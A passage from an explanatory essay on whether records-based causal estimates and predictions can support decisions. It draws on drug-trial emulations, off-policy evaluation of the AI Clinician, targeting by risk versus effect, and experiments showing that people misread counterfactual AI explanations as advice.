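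Good results on more simulated data would show only that the network works on data generated in ways similar to its training data. A test like the Facebook one would be much more informative, because developers don't choose how the confounding arises.

### Drug trials and insurance records

Medical records have given much better results under favourable conditions. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, which imitated 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. The team tried to reproduce each trial's patients, treatments, outcome and follow-up period as closely as the claims data allowed. They matched people starting one treatment with similar people starting the other, aiming to balance the groups on more than 100 characteristics. They publicly registered each plan before analysing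 how the treatments related to outcomes.

The results below are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of the bad outcome under the tested treatment divided by the rate under the comparison treatment, so a ratio below 1 favours the tested treatment.

| Trial | Type of drug | Trial result | Records before matching | Records after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
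| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET | Blood pressure | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER, matching removed most of the error. In HORIZON-PFT, the unmatched records showed no benefit, and matching recovered much of the benefit. In ONTARGET, matching removed about half the error but still left an apparent benefit that the trial had not found. The IMPACT estimate had the wrong direction, and its statistical uncertainty was too small to indicate the error. A decision-support system using this estimate would have advised against a treatment that lowered the rate of the bad outcome by 15%.

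Across the programme, the correlation between the trials' results and the matched estimates was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. A close imitation needed good equivalents for the comparison treatment and the outcome, and a trial design that avoided certain features not found in ordinary care. The team had chosen all 32 trials because claims data seemed suitable for imitating them, and it separated close from loose imitations after the results were known. A correlation of 0.93 is therefore probably higher than an analyst should expect on a new question.

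Two of the trials were still running when the team registered its plans and produced its estimates, so nobody could have tuned the analysis to match their results. Both estimates agreed with the trials. But neither trial found a clear difference between treatments, and one was compatible with any hazard ratio from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of estimates would have agreed with it.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, looked for reasons why some imitations had failed. In 29 of the pairs, three differences explained most of the disagreement beyond chance:

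- Treatment started in hospital, where claims data don't record it.
- The trial made patients stop some of their existing drugs when it began.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it too soon.

The second difference can mean that a trial and insurance records measure different effects. Suppose a trial takes patients off their old inhaler and gives half of them a new one containing the same ingredient plus another. The other half have lost a drug that may have been helping them, so the trial partly measures the harm of stopping it. Insurance records of people who switch from one inhaler to another do not contain that comparison.

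If Heyard and colleagues are right, many of the failures came from comparing answers to different questions rather than from hidden confounders. However, they chose the three differences by testing 1,024 combinations of ten features on only 29 pairs, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Results from a wider range of studies

A larger review gives this explanation less support. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The average effect was almost the same in the trials and the imitations, but in 41% of pairs the estimate from records differed from the trial's by 20% or more. A correction published in July 2026 fixed several data errors and lowered the overall correlation from 0.59 to 0.58.

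The review's best model of design differences, which included delayed effects and treatment starting in hospital, explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Heyard and colleagues' result. Still, it only weakly supports the review's conclusion that mismatched designs are the main reason for disagreement. Stopping existing drugs, which mattered a lot in RCT-DUPLICATE, made no detectable difference in the review.

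Estimates from cancer registries have agreed less well with trials. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, used a national American database to imitate 141 trials. The correlation between the registry estimates and the trials' survival results was 0.17 before adjustment and 0.26 after. The last column of this table gives the share of estimates that fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval, a standard range of uncertainty around its result.

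| Study | Pairs | Correlation | Within the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Wang and Schneeweiss, other imitations | 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Kumar and colleagues, after adjustment | 141 | 0.26 | 70% |

The median cancer trial had only 396 patients, and trials that small have wide intervals that can include quite inaccurate estimates. The cancer registry could therefore be less reliable than the records in the 2026 review, even though the two look similar in the last column. Small trials also give noisy results, so even perfect registry estimates would not have correlated perfectly with them.

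More worryingly, the adjusted registry analysis found a significant difference in survival for 57 of the 92 cancer trials that had found none. The registry samples were much larger, so some of these may have been real differences that the trials were too small to detect. But the registry does not record laboratory results or performance status, a measure of how well a patient manages everyday activities. If doctors reserve aggressive treatment for fitter patients, it will appear to prolong life even when it doesn't.

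Careful design can prevent some errors without any new data. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that used a patient registry to imitate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The study's estimates agreed with the trial, but conventional analyses of the registry gave the opposite result. A common mistake in such analyses is to count patients as treated from a date before their treatment began. Anyone who died before starting treatment can't be in the treated group, so the treatment seems to keep people alive.

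Another limitation of most of this evidence is that analysts usually knew the trial's result before they started. Only 35% of the studies in the 2026 review had a public protocol or registration. The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues, which found that studies of routine health data published before the corresponding trials tended to overestimate treatment effects markedly. But those studies were not designed to imitate particular trials, so the error may be due to poor design as well as to analysts not knowing the trial's result.

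Agreement on average also doesn't show that any one estimate is reliable. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews and found that observational studies and trials agreed fairly well on average. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed what it classed as extreme differences, and in 17.6% the difference was statistically significant and the two estimates pointed in opposite directions.

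### Scoring a sequence of decisions

The comparisons so far involve a single choice, such as which drug to start. A system that advises on treatment hour by hour needs a decision rule for a whole sequence of choices. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well such a rule would perform, using records of decisions that people made in some other way.

The method extends the inverse weighting used at the plant. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the formula for medical decisions:

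expected result of the new rule = average over the records of (chance of the recorded action under the new rule ÷ its chance under the old practice) × recorded result

Suppose the plant wants to estimate the trip rate under the rule "reduce load on hot shifts only". The log has 400 hot shifts with reduced load and 120 trips, and 400 normal shifts at full load with 40 trips. Operators followed the rule on 80% of hot shifts and 80% of normal shifts, so each of these 800 shifts gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The other 200 shifts went against the rule and get a weight of zero. The weighted total is 200 trips per 1,000 shifts, which is the correct answer. As before, this method relies on the log containing every confounder.

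For a sequence of decisions, the analyst multiplies the weights from all the steps. If people took the recommended action half the time at every step, only one record in 1,024 would match the recommendations for ten steps, and it would get a weight of 1,024. The table shows how many of 10,000 records would be left.

| Decisions in the sequence | Followed 50% of the time at each step | Followed 90% of the time at each step |
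|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 |
| 18 | Fewer than 1 | 1,501 |

Ten records are too few to judge a treatment rule. If the rule's true death rate were 20%, all ten patients would still survive about one time in nine. The problem is worse when a computer searches many rules for the best one. If it scores 100 rules, all with a true death rate of 20%, on ten separate records each, about 11 of them will show no deaths, and the computer will recommend one of those.

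Overlap can also fail completely, as in Feng and colleagues' example of a hospital that always starts dialysis when creatinine, a marker of kidney function, rises above a fixed level.

Analysts can reduce the problem by penalising rules that depart from current practice, as Weisenthal describes. The right-hand column shows why this helps. But the rule can then improve on current practice only in small ways, and with a large enough penalty it copies what doctors already do. Analysts can also build a model of how patients change after each treatment and use it to simulate the new rule. This always produces an estimate, but where the records have no relevant data, the estimate comes from the model's extrapolation.

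### The AI Clinician

The best-known case of this approach is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it on American intensive-care records, which they divided into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible doses into 25 combinations. They estimated that following the system's recommendations would have led to better results than doctors had achieved, and reported that deaths were lowest among patients who had received the doses it would have recommended.

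That pattern of deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill with a 5% risk of death, and 200 are severely ill with a 40% risk. The dose does not affect anyone's risk of death. Doctors' doses match the system's for 75% of the mild cases, where the choice is easy, and for 25% of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
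|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the recommendation | 600 | 50 | 50 | 8% |
| Dose did not match | 200 | 150 | 70 | 20% |

Following the recommendations seems to cut deaths by more than half, although it has no effect on them. An analyst could correct this error by comparing equally sick patients. The AI Clinician grouped patients into 750 states to try to do this, but the grouping helps only if patients in the same state are alike in everything that influenced their doctors.

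The formal estimate of the rule's performance was limited by the shortage of data described above. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps, each with 25 possible dose combinations, so doctors could easily depart from the recommendations more than half the time. According to Feng and colleagues, the sepsis studies of this period and their critics showed that a model can predict outcomes well and still make unsafe recommendations.

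The 2018 results came entirely from patients whom doctors had treated without the system, so they couldn't show what happens when doctors receive its advice. Prospective evidence, which comes from following patients while a system is in use, is still scarce in this field. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, reviewed 417 studies and listed insufficient prospective validation among the main obstacles to using AI in emergency and intensive care.

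They also describe a newer system that recommends a type of breathing support. In 1,261 intensive-care stays, patients whose treatment agreed with its advice were less likely to need a ventilator or to die. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of the system's potential, but the comparison is the same kind as in the table above.

### Tracing faults that engineers cause on purpose

Engineers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can break something deliberately and check whether a tool finds the cause. This is a common way to test root-cause tools, which are designed to identify the component responsible for a fault in a computer system or plant. Because the engineers caused the fault by intervening, they know the right answer.

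Suppose that, in a cooling system, pump speed affects coolant flow, and flow affects temperature. Engineers half-close a valve. Flow falls by 4 times its usual variation, and temperature rises by 9 times its own. A simple baseline picks the measurement that has moved furthest from normal, so it wrongly picks temperature. A causal tool checks whether each measurement matches what its direct causes would predict. The temperature is normal for such a low flow, but the flow is too low for the pump's speed, so the tool correctly picks flow.

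Suppose the engineers disable a fan instead, which raises the temperature but doesn't change the flow. Both methods find the fault. If most of the faults in a test are like this one, a causal tool can get an excellent score even if its causal graph contributed nothing, so the test needs a simple baseline. The tool also needs a correct graph. If the graph lacked the arrow from flow to temperature, the tool would flag temperature as a second fault when the valve closed.

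Even a fair test covers only the faults that engineers think to inject. Injected faults are often sudden and occur one at a time, but in real use a bearing may wear out over months while a filter slowly clogs.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The amount of data does not separate reliable estimates from biased ones. The Facebook test used 7.9 billion user records, and the cancer registry analyses covered 1.3 million patients, compared with 85,000 in the trials. With so many records, even a badly biased estimate can look very precise.

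Two conditions seem to matter most for a single decision. The records must contain the main reasons why some cases received the action and others didn't, and they must allow the analyst to ask the same question as the experiment. The Facebook test isolates the first condition. It compared the same ads, users and outcomes in the same weeks, so a mismatch in design can't explain the errors it found. The second condition was probably the main difficulty in some of the looser imitations of drug trials. For a sequence of decisions, enough people must also have followed the recommended sequence, or something close to it.

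There is only weak evidence that records work best for comparing two similar drugs, even though a doctor's choice between them may be almost arbitrary. Heyard and colleagues found that whether the imitated trial used a placebo explained little of the disagreement between results from records and trials. The 2026 review found no clear link between how well an imitation reproduced the trial's comparison treatment and how closely its results agreed with the trial's.

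Nobody can confirm from the records alone that the first condition holds, but an organisation can test its method against an experiment where one exists. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a workflow in which researchers first reproduce a good trial from records, then apply the same design to patients the trial left out, such as older people or those with several illnesses. The plant could do something similar by setting the load at random on one unit for a few months and checking whether the estimate from the log matches the result. If it does, engineers have some reason to trust log-based estimates for similar units where the same crews make the decisions. They would have much less reason to do so for a unit with different crews, who may reduce load for reasons the log does not record.

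## When a prediction is enough for a decision

Effect estimates from records can be several times too large, so a decision-support system that relies on them may give operators a less accurate estimate than a plain prediction would. Baseline risk is easier to estimate, and developers can check it against outcomes in cases where nobody acted. Some economists also argue that operators need only the baseline risk for many decisions.

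### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because she already knows what an umbrella does and that carrying one won't change the weather. If getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day, she should take it whenever that chance is above 20%.

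They express the difference in an equation, which in words is:

value of acting = direct value of the action, given the outcome + value of any change the action makes to the outcome

A rain dance has no direct value, so deciding whether to do one requires knowing whether it causes rain. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, and its usefulness depends only on whether it rains, so a prediction is enough. A model for the umbrella decision can use any input that predicts rain, including the number of other people carrying umbrellas.

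More generally, a prediction is enough if the operator already knows what the action would do in each situation she might face. According to Raji and colleagues, people must know enough about how decisions change outcomes to work out how every past case on record would have gone under each possible decision. This is still causal knowledge, but in the umbrella example it comes from experience rather than from a model fitted to the data.

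Jailing a defendant before trial is close to the umbrella case. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so the effect of detention equals the risk that the defendant would miss court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using predictions in these decisions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They add that these gains depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions, which are hard to get when the records lack outcomes for detained defendants. A risk score also doesn't measure detention's other effects, such as whether time in jail makes someone more likely to offend later.

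### Surgery for patients who will not live to benefit

The 2015 article's main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation improves a patient's life for years, but recovery is painful and takes months, so it makes little sense for someone who will die soon. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They trained a model on 65,395 of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest.

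Of all the patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, 43.5% died in that period. (The article's text gives 56%, but only 43.5% fits its other numbers.) If Medicare had given operations to eligible patients at medium risk instead of the riskiest 10%, it would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million to people who would benefit. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

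A prediction is enough here only if the operation doesn't affect who dies, and if the patients most likely to die don't benefit more from it than others while alive. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the first condition by leaving out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. For the second, they checked signs of a painful joint, such as physiotherapy and injections, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted risk. These checks make it fairly convincing that a prediction is enough, though some of the operations may have treated fractures, which a surgeon can't postpone.

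Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), two of whom also co-wrote the article, calculate in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* that algorithms for regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would each produce large benefits at no net cost to the government. They treat this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but do not say that governments should necessarily expand these uses now.

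### Choosing by risk or by effect

Many actions are less dependable than an umbrella. Suppose a plant has 200 machines and enough staff to inspect 100 of them.

| | Failure risk if not inspected | Failure risk if inspected | Failures prevented by inspecting all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 machines) | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Group B (100 machines) | 30% | 10% | 20 |

A planner who chooses by risk will inspect group A and prevent 5 failures, while choosing by effect would mean inspecting group B and preventing 20. Picking 100 machines at random would prevent 12 or 13 on average, so following the risk predictions is worse than ignoring them. A more accurate risk model wouldn't help, because these predictions are already exactly right.

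The two decision rules differ only in what they compare with a threshold:

- Choosing by risk: act if the baseline risk is above the threshold.
- Choosing by effect: act if the action would lower the risk by more than the threshold.

An action's effect is the baseline risk multiplied by the share of that risk the action removes. Inspection removes a twelfth of the risk in group A and two-thirds in group B. If it removed the same share everywhere, the two rules would pick the same machines. Replacing a machine might remove nearly all the risk, which would prevent almost 60 failures in group A and almost 30 in group B. The risk score is therefore a good guide to which machines to replace, but a bad one for choosing inspections.

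Liu and colleagues describe a formal result that prediction is adequate for targeting exactly when there is a "sufficient action", which they summarise as one that improves outcomes for everyone, whatever their circumstances. That summary is too loose for a limited budget, since inspection improves outcomes in both groups. In their more accurate example, researchers in Los Angeles County predicted who would become homeless so that those people could be offered cash. Predictions are enough if the payments work so well that differences between recipients hardly matter.

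Courts also use the same risk score for two very different actions, detention and supervised release, which ranges from electronic monitoring to counselling. Cook County, Illinois, for a time recommended supervised release for defendants above a certain predicted risk. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more among riskier defendants, which supports the county's rule. But the estimated effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so a single risk threshold would impose the same supervision on people who benefit from it to different degrees. Liu and colleagues caution that these estimates can't settle what the county should do.

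In another case, an American programme required people to attend employment and training services if they had a high predicted risk of using up their unemployment benefit. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2003 study by Dan Black and co-workers improved on earlier predictions but found that predicted risk was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

### Experiments with offers and reminders

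Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is most likely to leave and making those people an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this practice with two field experiments. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes the experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some members' renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza then modelled how customers' responses varied with what each organisation knew about them.

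Choosing customers for an offer by their expected response, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Sometimes, making the offer to the customers at highest risk drove more of them away. Ascarza says in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* that many campaigns to keep customers have the opposite effect. Perhaps an offer reminds people that they can cancel their subscription.

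Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison between the two rules came from simulations on the experimental data, not from a further experiment. This approach is sound when a company has decided at random who gets an offer. Whichever customers a rule selects, some received the offer and some did not, so an analyst can compare the two groups. The analyst must test the rule on customers she did not use to build it, or its benefit will look too large.

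A larger study used the same approach for student aid. Students at the City University of New York's community colleges have to renew their applications for federal aid every year. In 2017, the university and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent extra texts and emails to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. The share who applied by the June deadline was 43% with the reminders and 37% without them. A second experiment in 2018, with 40,638 students, raised the share from 38% to 50%.

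In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the 2017 results to work out which students the colleges should remind if they could remind only half.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | A half |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
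| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a simple model based on the likelihood of applying | About 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to apply was considerably worse than picking students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is too weak to persuade students who are far from applying, and works best on those who are already close. Starting with the students most likely to apply worked well. When a large share of students got reminders, this approach beat the causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates effects by comparing similar students who did and did not get a reminder.

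The best rule assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor were 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of applying would gain 1.4 percentage points, one with a 50% chance would gain 6.5, and one with a 95% chance would gain 1.1. The rule therefore put students with chances near 50% first. The causal forest did worse because its estimates were noisy. The effects varied only moderately between students, and even 25,167 students were too few to measure that variation well. In simulations, the forest did best when the variation was much larger.

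The winning rule relied mostly on prediction, but the colleges could not have known before the experiment how to use it. There were plausible reasons to start with the students least likely to apply and plausible reasons to start with those most likely to. The predictions also came from the control group, who had received only the colleges' usual emails, so they measured how likely students were to apply without extra contact. Predictions from ordinary records would have mixed in the effect of staff chasing some of the students.

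Reminders are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the colleges could have sent them to everyone. Raji and colleagues recommend that organisations consider helping everybody or expanding the service, as well as refining how they choose who gets it.

### A wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice

Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost also argue for non-causal scores. Even a badly biased score can lead to the right choice in every case, because the exact size of an estimate often doesn't affect the decision. If an operator can treat a fixed number of cases, only their ranking matters. If she treats every case where the benefit exceeds the cost, the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of that threshold.

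Suppose an inspection at the plant is worth its cost if it lowers the failure risk by at least 10 percentage points.

| | Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Machines to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 points | 20 points | Group B |
| First estimate | −10 points | 50 points | Group B |
| Second estimate | 11 points | 20 points | Both groups |

The first estimate leads to the right decision even though it is far less accurate than the second, which is nearly correct but would waste 100 inspections. If the plant could do only 100 inspections, though, it would use them all on group B under either estimate.

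A precise score that was not designed to measure effects may even lead to better decisions than an unbiased but noisy estimate of them. Athey and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Fernández-Loría and Provost that found this can happen with baseline predictions. Suppose inspection would lower the risk by 10 points on one machine and 15 on another, and each estimated effect has a standard error of 10 points. The estimates will rank the two machines correctly only about 64% of the time. A risk score that ranked 75% of such pairs correctly would be a better guide.

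The argument fails when the bias varies enough between cases to change their order, as it does when the riskiest cases respond least. It can also fail when the operator has to decide whether to act at all. If the Facebook estimates described earlier had all been too high by the same factor, they would still have ranked the campaigns correctly, but advertisers could have kept paying for campaigns that lost money. Similarly, a company might rank customers correctly by their response to an offer without knowing where in the list the offer starts to drive people away.

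Whether a score puts cases in the right order is a causal question, and the planner can't answer it from records of uninspected machines. But finding the right order takes less data than measuring the effects precisely. Suppose the plant uses one round of 100 inspections to check 50 randomly chosen machines from each group, and compares them with the rest. The estimated effects would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points for group A and 15 for group B, but they would still put group B first nearly nine times out of ten. The trial round would also prevent 12 or 13 failures on average, compared with 5 if the planner chose machines by risk.

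### Helping the worst off or those who would gain most

Unlike a machine, a person may have a claim to help even when helping someone else would do more good. Suppose the two groups in the inspection example are families at risk of losing their homes, and a city has 100 places on a support programme. Giving the places to group B would prevent 20 families from losing their homes, compared with 5 for group A. But group A's risk would stay at 60% while group B's fell to 10%, widening the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 50. Giving the places to group A would narrow it to 25.

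Many American cities have prioritized people for housing support by risk, using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT that a caseworker goes through with each client in about an hour. Raji and colleagues describe it as assessing how likely someone is to return to homelessness within two years without more housing support. Cities adopted it after the federal government told them to set priorities in a standard way. According to Liu and colleagues, its developer has since said that cities should phase it out, after evaluations found that it may understate some people's vulnerability.

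Supporters of choosing by risk say that a society should protect its most vulnerable members first. They can add that baseline risk is easier to estimate than the effect of help. Supporters of choosing by effect reply that their rule prevents the most homelessness when places are scarce. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Raji and colleagues take a side, but both groups want organisations to make the choice openly. Liu and colleagues object when a preference for high-risk cases is "assumed under the guise of efficiency".

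By this arithmetic, a city that gives the places to group A values keeping one family housed there at least as much as keeping four housed in group B. It might defend this by arguing that families in group A are also ill or have nobody to take them in. That defence is weaker if the programme hardly works for them, because lowering their risk from 60% to 55% does little for the worst off. Raji and colleagues take a gap of this kind as a warning that an organisation may need to offer more intensive help.

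Prioritizing the people at highest risk is also fair to them only if the action helps them. Supervised release can give defendants useful services, but it can also subject them to surveillance, which may catch more breaches of the release conditions and leave them worse off. In the surgery example, using predicted risk would take operations away from the sickest patients, most of whom would have survived the year. American guidance on supervised release is divided. Liu and colleagues report that some of it calls for the least restrictive conditions that reasonably ensure court appearance and public safety. Choosing those conditions depends on knowing their effects. Other guidance directs limited resources to the people judged least likely to succeed.

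### Do the stakes settle it?

Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, a 2025 commentary, draw the boundaries mainly by what is at stake:

- A causal approach is generally mandatory when decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes, as medical treatment does. If nobody can verify the causal assumptions, that should be a "red flag" against using the system.
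- It is helpful but often not strictly necessary for routine decisions where mistakes cost little, such as recommending music or making marketing offers.
- It may be harmful where the assumptions are pure speculation, because it gives people false confidence in the system.

Whether an operator needs an effect estimate depends first on whether anyone already knows what the action does. The stakes then determine how sure of that the operator should be. They affect how harmful a wrong choice is, but not whether a prediction will lead to one. Retention offers and student reminders are fairly low-stakes, yet choosing people by risk backfired in some of the retention results and did worse than chance with the reminders. A prediction may be nearly enough for joint replacement, even though it is a serious medical decision.

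Kern and colleagues give hospital discharge, a high-stakes decision, as an example where prediction may be enough. They say that the decision to discharge a patient typically doesn't influence the course of the disease, but that developers should still make this assumption explicit. "Mandatory" therefore seems to mean that developers must reason about causes, not that they must always estimate effects. On that reading the rule is sensible, because the assumption about discharge would have been false for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

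The red flag is harder to apply. Any treatment system trained only on records would raise it, because a confounder might be missing. Applied strictly, the rule would require an experiment before a hospital used such a system. Returning to plain prediction would not avoid this problem because, as Kern and colleagues point out, decision rules based on predictions also rest on causal assumptions, which developers rarely state.

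They illustrate the possible harm with a hypothetical marketing system that wrongly assumes it has accounted for every confounder and credits a promotion with an entire increase in sales. The Facebook experiments are evidence that such mistakes happen. But the unadjusted figures would usually have misled advertisers even more than the better of the two causal methods did.

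## What operators know, and what they read into a recommendation

When developers don't state the causal assumptions behind a prediction, the operator has to supply her own. If she guesses wrong, even an accurate prediction can lead her to a worse choice than she would have made without it. But she may know facts about the case that aren't in the records, and her knowledge can correct the system if someone finds a way to use it.

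### Explanations mistaken for advice

Many systems show reasons alongside a score. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs and is often shown as a bar chart. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. Both describe the model, so they may be a poor guide to what the operator should change.

If the invented plant's log lacked temperature, a correct counterfactual explanation for a reduced-load shift would be that running at full load would have lowered the predicted risk from 25% to 18%. An operator who took this as advice would stop reducing load, and the equipment would trip more often.

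Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. The researchers split them at random into three groups:

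- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
- 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The explanations led participants to give stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but did not raise their expectations about who earns more above those of the group that saw only the prediction.

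The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It was undetectable for degree and sector (public or private), both of which people already thought could affect salary.

A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same pattern. Half the participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with salary does not necessarily cause it. Among people who saw explanations, the note lowered the recommendations to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. That is encouraging for such a simple remedy, although participants saw the note both at the start and before the questions, and a busy operator would not tolerate so many reminders. The note also seemed to lower ratings for almost all nine factors, so it may have made people more cautious in general without helping them distinguish plausible causes of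 a higher salary, such as a degree, from implausible ones, such as an office plant.

The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, answering questions about a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar domains, where people have less knowledge that could contradict the explanation. An experienced plant operator might be less affected, but Tešić and Hahn did not test experts.

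Other work suggests that people make this mistake with more than one kind of explanation. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, some participants took feature attribution as causal. One, considering how to improve their health, said the chart showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses a tool that rates job seekers' risk of long-term unemployment. Being over 55 may raise the rating, but a caseworker shown this as the explanation is likely to conclude that age itself causes the unemployment.

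Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that a feature with a higher attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon. Attributions can have a causal meaning if someone supplies a correct causal graph and the model fits well enough, but the causal information then comes from the graph.

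Asking operators which explanations they like will not reveal the problem. In four experiments with 731 people, *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* found that participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations did not help them predict the AI's decisions any better. Using a simple model does not prevent the problem either, since participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) were more likely to misinterpret explanations of models that seemed easy to understand.

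### Working backwards from a prediction

An operator who knows that a score is not advice still has to interpret it. If she believes that past crews left the load alone, she will take the temperature-only model's 34% for hot shifts as the baseline risk, but that risk is 50%.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the same prediction supports opposite actions, depending on what the clinician believes about the training data. A model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the clinician thinks the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, she will see a reason to treat this one heavily. If she thinks they had the heaviest treatment available, she will lean towards palliative care.

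The 2-Step Agent is a mathematical model of such a clinician. She first uses the prediction to revise her beliefs about the world, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. She never sees the training data, so she has to infer from the prediction how past patients were treated and what effect the treatment had. She then uses her revised beliefs to estimate the effect of treatment and choose an action.

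In the main simulation, two equations produce the records, with some random variation added to each:

- dose = 0.125 × body weight + 2
- months of survival = 12 − 0.1 × body weight + effect × dose

The true effect is one month per unit of dose. A patient of average weight, 80, would have received 12 units and survived 16 months. The predictive model uses only weight, and it correctly predicts 16. (It also predicts slightly longer survival for heavier patients, because they received larger doses.)

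The clinician has to choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives 20 if she expects it to add more than five months. It would really add ten. She knows the form of the equations but is unsure about the effect and about how much treatment past patients received. For a patient of average weight, a prediction of 16 months means that 4 + effect × average past dose = 16, so the effect must be 12 divided by the average past dose. If she is fairly sure what that dose was, the results are roughly these:

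| What the clinician believes beforehand | Gain she expects from 20 units, before the prediction | Gain she expects after it | Patient's survival without the prediction | Patient's survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 months | 10 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| The drug adds only 0.2 months per unit | 2 months | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Past patients received 30 units on average | 10 months | 4 months | 24 months | 14 months |

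The prediction is accurate in every row. In the middle row it leads her to correct her mistake, and the patient gains ten months. In the bottom row she was right about the drug and would have chosen the right dose without the prediction. But she reasons that if patients on 30 units lived only 16 months, the drug must be weak, so she halves the dose.

A wrong belief about past practice does harm here only if it pushes her estimate below five months. For that to happen, she would have to think the average dose had been above 24 units, twice the true figure. If she underestimated the average dose, the drug would look stronger than it is and she would still give 20 units.

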